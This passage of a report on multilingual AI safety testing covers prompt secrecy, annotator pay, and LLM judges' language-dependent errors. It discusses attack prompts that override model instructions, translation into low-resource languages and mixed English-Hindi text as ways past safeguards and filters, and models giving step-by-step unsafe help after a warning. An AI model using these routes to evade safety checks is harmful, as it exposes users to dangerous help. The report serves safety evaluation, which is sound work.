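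Datasets can also be misused. Attackers can use a public list of attack prompts that work, and a list of slurs can help harassers as well as moderators. Muhammad and colleagues published their tweets, word lists and individual labels, but asked that nobody use models trained on them to remove posts automatically. They want people with native or near-native knowledge of the language to stay involved. They have no obvious way to enforce this request once someone has downloaded the files.

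For most harms, the best compromise seems to be publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest. Outsiders can judge the quality of the hidden prompts from the public ones, as long as the team divides them at random. The case for secrecy is much stronger for biological weapons and serious hacking, because one leaked prompt could do more damage than a flawed test. The Forum recommends publishing the methods and overall results of these tests but keeping the prompts private.

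Even a secret test needs new prompts, because slang and frauds change and hidden prompts can still leak. One of Tattle's participants wanted prompts collected regularly for this reason. Replacing a quarter of the 12,000 prompts each year would take 1,250 hours and cost about $24,000 to $68,000 on the same assumptions. Few research grants pay for this upkeep. Sometimes the work can't be repeated, as with AfriHate, whose tweets came through free academic access that Twitter has since ended.

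Replacing prompts makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a model's score in Swahili improves after half the prompts have changed, the model may be safer or the new prompts may be easier. Keeping some old prompts for a year or two helps to distinguish the two, but those are also the most likely to have leaked.

### Pay, credit and ownership

Pay varies widely between projects, as the table shows. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests knowledge rather than safety, pays native speakers for each exam question they supply.

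| Project | Work | Pay in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| de Wynter and colleagues | Transcreating prompts | 19–54 an hour |
| de Wynter and colleagues | Scoring prompts | 10–46.50 an hour |
| Tasawong and colleagues | Labelling and translating | 18 an hour |
| *SEA-Guard* | Reviewing samples | 18 an hour |
| *MRMR* | Annotating and checking | 7 an hour, before a quality adjustment |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Supplying exam questions | 0.50–0.70 a question, before bonuses |

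Paying 50 cents per item may be fair for copying out an existing question, which takes a minute or two. Someone who spent 15 minutes writing an original prompt would earn two dollars an hour. Paying per item also rewards people for writing quickly, which in a safety dataset tends to produce many versions of the same obvious request.

Local wages are harder to judge. A team with a fixed budget can cover more languages by paying Swahili speakers a good Kenyan wage instead of what Danish speakers earn. But the work is the same, and the Swahili speaker is often harder to replace. Paying above the local minimum wage, as Muhammad and colleagues did, rules out the worst exploitation but doesn't settle how much a company that sells its products worldwide should pay for knowledge it can't get elsewhere.

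Some contributors get credit instead of money. *INCLUDE-2.0* makes contributors choose between payment and co-authorship of the paper. A salaried professor can easily choose co-authorship, but a student who needs the money has to give up a publication that might have helped them get a job. The co-authors who did half the reviewing for XL-SafetyBench received no separate pay, so a budget based only on its invoices would leave out their work.

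Tattle names its experts and describes their work, and one participant asked for contributors to receive credit. But credit can also be dangerous, and an activist who writes prompts about police violence or a banned separatist movement might prefer to stay anonymous. Contributors should be able to choose whether to be named, and to have both pay and credit if they want them.

People also disagree about who should control the finished data. The participant who asked for credit also wanted the prompts released under a licence, even a commercial one. Open release lets a local start-up test its chatbot for free, but it lets a foreign company that has contributed nothing do the same. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, takes a stricter approach to its recordings of spoken Māori. It acts as their guardian, not their owner, and its licence is meant to ensure that any benefits go back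 to the people the recordings came from.

Such a licence would suit some safety datasets, but someone has to answer requests, and enforcing its rules takes money. It also requires deciding who speaks for a language. A Māori broadcaster can reasonably claim to represent its community, but no single body could represent several hundred million Hindi speakers. The prompts that some of them wrote for Tattle were often about the prejudices Hindi speakers hold against each other.

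## Judging answers in many languages

A safety test needs a way to decide whether each answer is safe, as well as a set of prompts. A test with 12,000 prompts and five models produces 60,000 answers, so most teams use an LLM judge and have people check a sample. Every judge makes mistakes, but these mistakes do the most damage when they are more common in some languages than in others. If a judge misses more unsafe answers in Telugu than in English, models will look safer in Telugu than they are.

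### Two models in ten languages

Governments' AI safety institutes designed their joint test partly to find out how far testers can trust a judge. Singapore led the work in early 2025, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Vij and colleagues published the full report in January 2026. The institutes tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

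The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing datasets. Of these, 251 were attack prompts meant to override a model's instructions, 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then also labelled the answers, and their labels overrode the model's when the two differed.

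On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't specify which model received which score. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but none fell more than about 15% behind. Protection was weakest against the attack prompts. Japan's institute found that 63.7% of these prompts succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

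These results are weak evidence about today's chatbots, because both models are several generations old. They also come from a single run in each language, although a few repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave consistent results. Farsi and Telugu had only one reviewer each. The findings about the judge are probably more useful, because testers still use judges in much the same way.

### A warning followed by help

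The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on 5% or less. Those four include Swahili and Malay, which have much less text online than French or Japanese, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the pattern. Different people checked each language, so a high figure may reflect strict reviewers rather than a poor judge.

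They disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson. Both models refused the English version. When the prompt was in Telugu, one of them gave step-by-step instructions that ended with a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. The answer was entirely in English, so the judge's weak Telugu is unlikely to explain the mistake. The judge seems to have treated any mention of ethics as enough to accept an answer.

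Japan's institute published full counts for 400 prompts from the MLCommons dataset, which show what kinds of mistakes the judge made.

| Answers to 400 Japanese prompts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge flagged about half of the first model's unsafe answers and just over a third of the second's. It never flagged an answer that people considered acceptable. A team that rechecked only the flagged answers would have found no judging mistakes and missed the 59 unsafe answers that the judge passed. Human checks therefore need to include plenty of answers that the judge passed.

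A judge that misses refusals will also understate over-refusal. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Farsi answers, points out that Farsi speakers may find a blunt "no" impolite, and the models often gave an explanation before refusing. A judge that relies on how refusals look in English will miss many of these.

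The Farsi results also include a mistake in the other direction. One prompt was for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English ballad, whose hero was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi one, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. One example can't establish a general bias, but swapping names in a few hundred answers would be an easy way to look for one.

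The headline disagreement rates are hard to interpret because they may combine two questions, whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is a refusal. The French team reports that the judge and the reviewers disagreed on 3% of answers for the first question and 8% for the second, at least on two of the three datasets. That suggests the French headline figure of 8.3% at least partly reflects disagreement about refusals. The true rates may also be higher, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may have deferred to some of them.

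Japan's team recommended hiding the judge's verdicts from human reviewers in future. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' next joint exercise, which tested models that carry out tasks with software tools. The exercise used two judges instead of one, but the human reviewers could still see the judges' verdicts.

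### How a judge can hide a real difference

Three numbers determine the unsafe rate that a judge reports: the true unsafe rate (p), the share of unsafe answers the judge catches (s), and the share of safe answers it labels safe (c).

Measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The answers that a judge flags include unsafe answers that it correctly catches and safe answers that it wrongly flags. A model could be less safe in Telugu than in English, and the judge could also be less reliable in Telugu.

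| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate (p) | 20% | 25% |
| Unsafe answers caught (s) | 95% | 70% |
| Safe answers passed (c) | 98% | 95% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 20.6% | 21.3% |

The judge's mistakes shrink a real gap of five percentage points to less than one. In Telugu, the judge misses 7.5 unsafe answers in every 100 and wrongly flags 3.75 safe ones, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. A tester who saw only the last row would conclude the model was about equally safe in both languages.

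Something similar may have happened in the joint test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the judge's results looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers. Differences between the judge and the experts appeared only when the experts read the answers, and were most noticeable in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

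When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed violations do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which only 0.1% of items break the rules. A model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce an estimate almost double the true rate. This matters for the safest current chatbots, which give unsafe answers to fewer than one harmful request in a hundred. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers in Hindi and none in English, the unsafe rate in Hindi could look several times higher even if the chatbot were equally safe in both languages.

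### Correcting the measured rate

Testers who know the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

For the Telugu example, this gives (0.2125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25, or 25%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To use it, people must label a sample of the answers that the judge has labelled, with enough unsafe answers to estimate s and enough safe ones to estimate c.

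The sample of human-labelled answers also has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that is right about 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other. If the measured rate is 30%, it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to get a 95% interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited test prompts. That is still too imprecise to detect a five-point gap between languages.

With the invented figures for English and Telugu, and unlimited prompts, a tester using the judge would need about 750 human-labelled answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Without the judge, people would need to grade about 1,090 answers in each language, so the judge saves only about a third of the human work. With the 1,200 prompts per language in the basic budget worked out earlier, the correction couldn't give the tester an 80% chance even if the judge's error rates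 were known exactly, so the team would do better to have people grade all the answers.

Measuring the judge's errors only in English saves money, but using those error rates to correct results in other languages can fail. In the example, the correction would change the measured Telugu rate from 21.3% to 20.7%, and the tester would miss almost the whole gap despite using an accepted statistical method.

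A judge's error rates can also differ between models in the same language. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. For each model, Fiedler calculated s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one case, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the other model's results led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better.

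Those questions were not about safety, but the Japanese counts fit the same pattern, since the judge caught 51% of one model's unsafe answers and 37% of the other's. The second figure is based on only 30 answers, so the difference could be chance. It could also be real, because a judge that rates answers as safer when they include warnings will miss more of the unsafe answers from a model that gives more warnings. Ideally, then, people would check a sample for every combination of model and language, but few teams have the resources to do this.

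### Higher marks for the same answer

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. Developers also use reward models, which score answers during training so that a model learns to give better ones. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, professionally translated from English. A consistent evaluator would give each answer roughly the same score in every language.

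The LLM judges and reward models scored answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic higher than the same answers in English, French and Italian. The LLM judges' average scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text online (a rank correlation of −0.81).

The usual test of these evaluators doesn't show whether they score one language higher than another. Researchers give an evaluator a good and a bad answer to the same question and count how often it prefers the good one. Many evaluators did so more than 90% of the time. But a safety filter usually accepts every answer above a fixed score. If an evaluator adds the same bonus to every Ukrainian answer, its rankings stay the same, but the filter accepts more bad answers. One reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and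 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, though this explained only part of the effect. Setting a separate cut-off for each language would solve the problem for most ordinary messages, but the system would first have to identify the language. In a test with prompts that mixed English and Hindi, a language detector labelled 44% of them as English, and the evaluator then accepted 75% of the answers instead of the intended 50%. People in India often mix the two languages, so even users who aren't trying to get around the filter could get the wrong cut-off.

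Lucas and colleagues report a more basic failure in their review, with reward models choosing the better answer only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than guessing. This result and the 90% figure could both be right, because the review relies on older studies and covers languages such as Hausa and Igbo, which have far less text than Hindi or Hebrew. An evaluator may rank answers well in Hindi but score them too generously, and barely be able to tell good answers from bad ones in Igbo.

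### Whether newer judges do better

Newer judges are better at choosing between answers. In *mR3* (2025), a family of judges trained on 72 languages beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual tests. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes another specially trained judge that was more accurate than both its base model and a much larger multilingual judge. However, these tests mostly measure whether a judge prefers the better answer, so they wouldn't show whether it scores answers too highly in some languages.

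Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two later judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. With a single cut-off, the share of answers to safety questions that the judges accepted differed between languages by up to 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 for Qwen3-32B. Newer models have since replaced both, and the best current models very probably understand Hindi and Telugu better. That should reduce mistakes that come from misreading an answer. It may do less to reduce mistakes on answers that give a warning and then help, which the judge also got wrong in English.

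A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) warns, so greater consistency does not prove that a judge has improved. The judge tested in that paper was more consistent between languages on a set of exam questions than on a set of story endings (kappa 0.55 versus 0.24), but it was right less often (56% of the time versus about 74%). In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge tested, but its verdicts on the same content in different languages agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54 at best).

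Two judges can also report different rates for the same answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label one model's answers to the MultiJail prompts. Of about 315 answers in English, GPT-4o labelled nine unsafe and Claude eight. In Korean, GPT-4o labelled 34 unsafe and Claude 49. In Swahili, their counts of unsafe answers were nearly equal, but GPT-4o labelled 94 other answers invalid and Claude 71. The choice of judge would therefore affect how much of the model's apparent safety in Swahili a team attributed to confusion.

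When Azime and colleagues tested models as judges for AfriGuard, up to 70% of the judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the instructions made clear that the model was acting as a judge. A team that dropped the missing verdicts would probably lose many of the most harmful prompts and make the tested model look safer than it is.

Many researchers never check their LLM judge in the languages where they use it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or established labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those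 used judges on answers in low-resource languages. Ten papers relied entirely on OpenAI's GPT models, so a weakness in those models could affect all ten.

Even when researchers check an AI judge properly, publishing only one figure for all languages can hide poor judging in some of them. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge about 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages and had bilingual reviewers check a 5% sample. Overall agreement was respectable (kappa 0.64), but the judge could get that result by being excellent in Hindi and poor in a smaller language. Akinode and colleagues compared their judge with native speakers in six African languages and found that agreement was lower in languages with less text and in less widely supported scripts. They also left out answers on which all three reviewers chose different labels, so the remaining answers were probably easier to judge than average.

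### When the reviewers disagree

A judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests spoken prompts that mix languages, two people gave the same label 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, and the judge matched them in 85% of comparisons. The judge almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. Most of its disagreements with people were about whether an answer was harmful or merely irrelevant.

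People agree less about how to label answers in some languages than in others. For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 answers in each of nine languages. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 in English and 0.82 in Spanish, but between 0.70 and 0.76 in the other seven. German, at 0.72, was barely higher than Bengali, so a lack of text in a language does not explain the lower agreement. With only 100 answers per language, small differences between these figures are unreliable.

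Some disagreement is plainly error. In the joint test, four people reviewed Korean answers and often disagreed. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, occasionally because the judge's explanation persuaded them. Clearer instructions and more reviewers would help with such mistakes.

Other disagreements arise because reviewers apply different standards. One prompt in the joint test asked how a character in a digital war had learned to disable copyright protection. The model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. The rest may have come from reviewers judging similar answers differently, so a model could appear less safe in French partly because the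 French reviewer was stricter.

Written guidelines can hide differences in reviewers' judgment without resolving them. One answer explained how to make fake videos of a public figure but carried a warning, so the Cantonese reviewer accepted it, as the guidelines required, despite finding the rule questionable. The label in the results therefore reflects the guidelines rather than the reviewer's own view of what was safe.

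Teams can partly separate error from real disagreement by asking reviewers to relabel some answers a few weeks later. A reviewer who gives a different label the second time was probably unsure or careless. If two reviewers both stick to their labels because they apply different standards, hiring a third won't show that either was wrong. It is then better to publish the individual labels, or separate results for each standard, as Ashraf and colleagues did with the government's and the opposition's viewpoints.

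The correction formula can't handle this kind of disagreement, because s and c require every answer to be either safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues state that they assume people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. If four Korean reviewers split evenly over an answer, there is no correct verdict, and a tester who picks one side anyway may count the judge's reasonable verdict as a mistake.

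## What score differences between languages show

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of a test's harmful prompts in English and 15% in Yoruba. The gap could have any of four causes, or several at once, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone what to fix.

| Possible cause | What happens in Yoruba | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | The model understands the request and helps anyway | Ask the model separately what the user wants |
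| Weaker comprehension | The model misses the harmful purpose or gives an irrelevant answer | Ask the same question, and read the answers that count as safe |
| Faulty prompt | The translation asks for something different | Have native speakers compare the two versions |
| Faulty grade | The judge or reviewer mislabels the answer | Have people regrade a sample in each language |

More safety training in Yoruba would help with weak safeguards but wouldn't fix a bad translation. One cause can also hide another, since a model with weak safeguards can look safe if it understands the prompts poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, therefore reports both the attack success rate and the share of prompts that the model understood (the comprehension rate).

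### Whether the model understood the request

*Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) makes this comparison for 105 harmful requests. Each cell of the table shows how often the model recovered the request's intent, followed by how often it gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | English | Zulu | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% / 1.9% | 92.4% / 7.6% | 93.3% / 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% / 1.9% | 99.0% / 18.1% | 97.1% / 21.0% |
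| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.1% / 2.9% | 87.6% / 26.7% | 85.7% / 41.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% / 0% | 79.0% / 31.4% | 81.0% / 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 0% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 41.0% / 12.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash understood Yoruba almost as well as English but gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often in Yoruba. If the translations and grades are accurate, its safeguards must be weaker in Yoruba. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers in Yoruba less often than Gemini, but it understood fewer than half of the requests. If it gave unsafe answers only to requests it understood, it did so for about 30% of them. All five models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

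Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found another sign of weaker safeguards. They gave ten models a harmful request and a link to a web page that would help with it. A model could still refuse to help after opening the page. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages.

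The team also asked for summaries of harmless pages, to check whether models simply open more pages of every kind when the request isn't in English. The four commercial models opened about 95% of the harmless pages in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The models could evidently still follow instructions in Igbo but were much worse than in English at recognizing which ones to refuse.

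The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, often failed to identify what a request was asking for in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise each request's goal, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time in these languages, compared with 99.2% in English. Real refusals made up 70% of the answers that counted as harmless in English, but only 27% in Igbo. Most of the others were failures to do the task. A language model sorted these answers into refusals and failures, and nobody checked its work by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

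A third approach is to look inside the model. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, recorded the internal activity of small open models as they read harmful and safe prompts in English. The difference between the two averages is a pattern that earlier research has linked to refusal. They then calculated the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English pattern reappeared:

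Retained signal = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100%

The dot is a product that is large when two patterns point the same way, so a perfect match gives 100%. For literal translations, 11 of the 12 published model-language combinations kept less than 10% of the signal, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

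Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful ideas but don't connect them to their safeguards. Their evidence is that literal translations and locally adapted versions of the prompts produced nearly identical patterns. But two versions of a Hausa prompt share many words, so they would probably produce similar patterns even in a model that understood neither. Since models of similar size misunderstood most of the requests in Igbo and Lao, poor comprehension may account for much of the lost signal.

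### An equation for the parts of a gap

Exam boards have long had a similar problem. If pupils in one region do badly on a question, they may know less, or the question may be unfair to them. Boards use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, apply it to chatbots. Their equation gives the chance that a model responds safely to a particular prompt in a particular language:

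P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
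| τ | How much harder this one prompt is in this one language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.7 in Bengali, the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If a native speaker then finds a mistranslation in the Bengali prompt, and correcting it reduces τ to zero, the chance rises to 85%, which means the mistranslation caused most of the gap between the two languages.

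The symbols don't match the four causes one-to-one. Poor safeguards and poor comprehension can both lower δ. The equation has no symbol for the judge, so if the judge scores Bengali answers too harshly in general, γ will be too high and Bengali will seem harder than it is. The equation can narrow down where a gap arises, but people still have to read the prompts and answers to find out why.

The estimates also depend on assumptions. Only the difference between δ and γ affects the result, so the answers alone can't show whether a language is hard for every model or every model happens to be weak in it. Similarly, what looks like a high γ could instead be many high τ values. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose results were most similar across languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for these prompts and small for most others.

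Repeating the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference considerably changed the list of the 100 prompts with the highest τ. On average, two lists shared about 55 prompts. That is far more than chance would produce, but a prompt's appearance on one list isn't enough reason to rewrite it.

### More unsafe answers in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, which gave 61 configurations of model and setting. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers in total.

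Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages, although earlier research had led the team to expect the most unsafe answers in languages with little text. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. They represent far fewer than 22 models because most models were tested at several settings. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the team had expected.

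Failure to understand the prompts doesn't seem to explain the result. The team checked the Grok answers and found that only 2.2% showed misunderstanding, too few to account for the gap. When it repeated the study with prompts from XSafety, another translated dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again did worse in English, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The reversal is therefore probably not specific to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

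The prompts may work better in English simply because they were written in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared in XSafety. But XSafety is weak evidence against it, because it relied on Google Translate, and machine translation could also make an attack less effective. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found that in languages with plenty of text, models were safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to attack prompts. An attack that relies on subtle wording may well work only if the model can process the language well.

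The study also found many faults in MultiJail. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11%, although the translations were done by hand. One translation turned a request about starting a car without its key into one about warming the car up. A language model rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these is a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, which a safe model ought to answer.

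Bad translation explained some of the most extreme τ values but only about 1% of the variation overall. Native speakers looked at 30 cases where the translation was perfect and τ was still extreme, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned American institutions, for example, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. But no native speaker rated the translations in Javanese or Swahili, the languages with the largest share of unusually hard prompts (44% and 34%), so bad translation could explain more of the variation in those two languages.

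### When twelve languages have to agree

*IndicSafe* translates 500 English prompts, written by researchers who knew South Asia, into 12 of the region's languages. The judge labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers got the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of the prompts.

The paper says this means that identical prompts yield different judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. A reader might think that switching from Hindi to Tamil alters the verdict nine times out of ten, but the figure counts a prompt as inconsistent if even one of the 12 answers differs. Suppose that each prompt has a usual label and that each language gets it with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that every language gets the usual label falls quickly as languages are added:

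| Languages | Each gets the usual label 84% of the time | Each gets it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% |
| 8 | 25% | 66% |
| 12 | 12% | 54% |

A model could therefore score about 12.8% even if its answers in any two languages agreed more than 70% of the time. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that mistakes in different languages are independent, and a model that makes a mistake in Hindi will often make it in Urdu too.

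Judging mistakes lower unanimous agreement even further. If a judge picked the right label 90% of the time, a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only 28% of the time. A change from "safe" to "refusal" also counts as a disagreement, although neither answer is harmful.

Some of the inconsistency is probably real and serious. A question about whether a particular caste is superior to the others led to an "unsafe" label in English and Hindi, but to "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Average agreement between pairs of languages would be a fairer measure, because adding a thirteenth language wouldn't automatically lower it. A separate count of the prompts that draw an unsafe answer in only some languages would also help.

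### Scoring rules that change the order

The same answers can get very different scores depending on the scoring method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares eight attack techniques, including translating the request into a low-resource language. A simple scorer that looked for the wording of a refusal counted 144 of 150 translated attacks as successes. A scorer trained for the task counted 94, and a third method counted only 4. Translation was the most successful of the eight techniques according to the first two methods and the least successful according to the third. Many of the answers neither refused nor helped. Of 50 answers from Vicuna, an early open model, that the trained scorer had flagged, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

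The ranking of models can change in the same way. In XL-SafetyBench, Param2 had a lower attack success rate than Sarvam, but most of Param2's answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Among the relevant, coherent answers, 89% of Param2's were unsafe, compared with 35% of Sarvam's.

By contrast, *Minionese* (2026) counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A model that produced more nonsense in Lao would look more dangerous under that rule and safer under the usual one. Two teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same Lao answers while both reporting an attack success rate.

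The choice of denominator also matters for models that use tools. In the web page test by Nawal and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-14B gave harmful help on about 31% of all English requests and 57% of all Haitian Creole requests. As a share of the pages it opened, the rate was higher for English, at 77.3% compared with 69.3%. The order differs because the model opened twice as many pages for Haitian Creole requests. The share of all requests is more useful for deciding whether to release the model.

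### What an average hides

A single score for many languages can hide a very bad result in one of them. Neuwinger and colleagues published attack success rates by language for several open models. The table summarises their results for ten of the 60 languages: Albanian, Amharic, Arabic, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bengali, Bosnian, Bulgarian and Chinese.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
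| Qwen 27B | 0.4% | 0.1% (Armenian) | 0.6% (Amharic, Basque) |
| GPT-OSS | 0.7% | 0.0% (Chinese) | 2.4% (Basque) |
| Gemma 31B | 5.0% | 3.6% (Arabic, Bengali) | 10.3% (Basque) |
| Llama 70B | 6.2% | 2.5% (Bosnian) | 14.0% (Bengali) |
| Apertus 70B | 14.4% | 9.0% (Amharic) | 19.9% (Bulgarian) |
| Olmo 32B | 14.8% | 3.0% (Chinese) | 25.8% (Albanian) |

Apertus and Olmo have almost the same average score, but a company should not treat them as interchangeable, because Olmo is much safer in Chinese (3.0% against 9.8%) and much less safe in Albanian (25.8% against 15.2%).

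Reporting the worst language as well as the average would reveal this, though the worst result is partly bad luck when each language has few prompts. If a model's true rate were exactly 5% in all 60 languages and each had 100 prompts, the model would have about an 80% chance of scoring 10% or more in at least one language. A tester should repeat the test with new prompts in the worst language before drawing conclusions about it.

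Outsiders often can't tell in which language a commercial model is least safe, because developers publish so few results by language. Anthropic's totals for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, combine seven languages. Under the website's instructions, the model helped with 0.47% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be 0.47% in every language, or 3.3% in Hindi and zero in the other six. Without those instructions, the model helped with 5.33% overall, so the rate could be as high as 37% in one language. Such uneven results are unlikely, but Anthropic could rule them out by publishing the rates for each language.

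*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking does not report multilingual performance.

### How much of a gap comes from translation

Two recent benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search) give some idea of how much bad translation can distort a comparison between languages. They test whether an agent completes tasks that have clear right answers, and don't test safety.

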